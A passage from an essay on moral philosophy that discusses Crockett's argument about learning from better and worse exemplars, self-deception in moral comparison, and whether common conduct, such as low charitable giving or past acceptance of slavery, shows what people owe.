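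This conflicts with the advice to use familiar exemplars, and the Korean and American experiments don't show which is right. People may find it easier to learn from a friend but also easier to resent one.

Crockett argues that people can also learn from those who are worse than they are. He imagines a woman who thinks she has no prejudice against foreigners. She reads what violent American xenophobes said about immigrants a century ago, and is ashamed to recognise some of her own reasoning in it. The few who later changed their minds also show her how she might change hers.

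Crockett says such comparisons work only if the person making them is looking for her own faults and not for the pleasure of feeling superior. This condition is hard to meet, since Kant's worry was that people deceive themselves about which of the two they are doing. Crockett suggests asking someone else whether one resembles the bad example. The doctor in Leeds could ask a nurse whether she is ever as curt with patients as the colleague everyone complains about. She would probably learn more from the answer than from noticing that she is kinder than the colleague.

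### What common conduct shows about duty

Other people's conduct sometimes changes a person's duties. Where nobody queues for the bus, a person probably has no duty to stand behind whoever arrived first. Common conduct also affects blame. A doctor who trained in a department where everyone was brusque has a partial excuse for being brusque herself, and her colleagues are badly placed to criticise her.

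What one's peers do is some evidence of how much sacrifice people can bear. If millions of people on ordinary wages gave away a tenth of their income and lived well, a well-paid consultant could hardly call that an unreasonable sacrifice. But the fact that few people give a tenth doesn't show that it is too much to ask. They may give less because few of their friends give that much, or because nobody has asked them to.

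A low average also doesn't show that people owe little. In the 1780s most Britons took slavery for granted, and an MP who aimed only to be as good as his peers would not have opposed it. Common conduct isn't a reliable guide to what people think their duties are either, as the American ethicists' dinners show. A consultant who gives 2 percent can fairly object if a colleague who gives the same calls her mean. But she suspects that they all ought to give more, and her colleagues may suspect it too.
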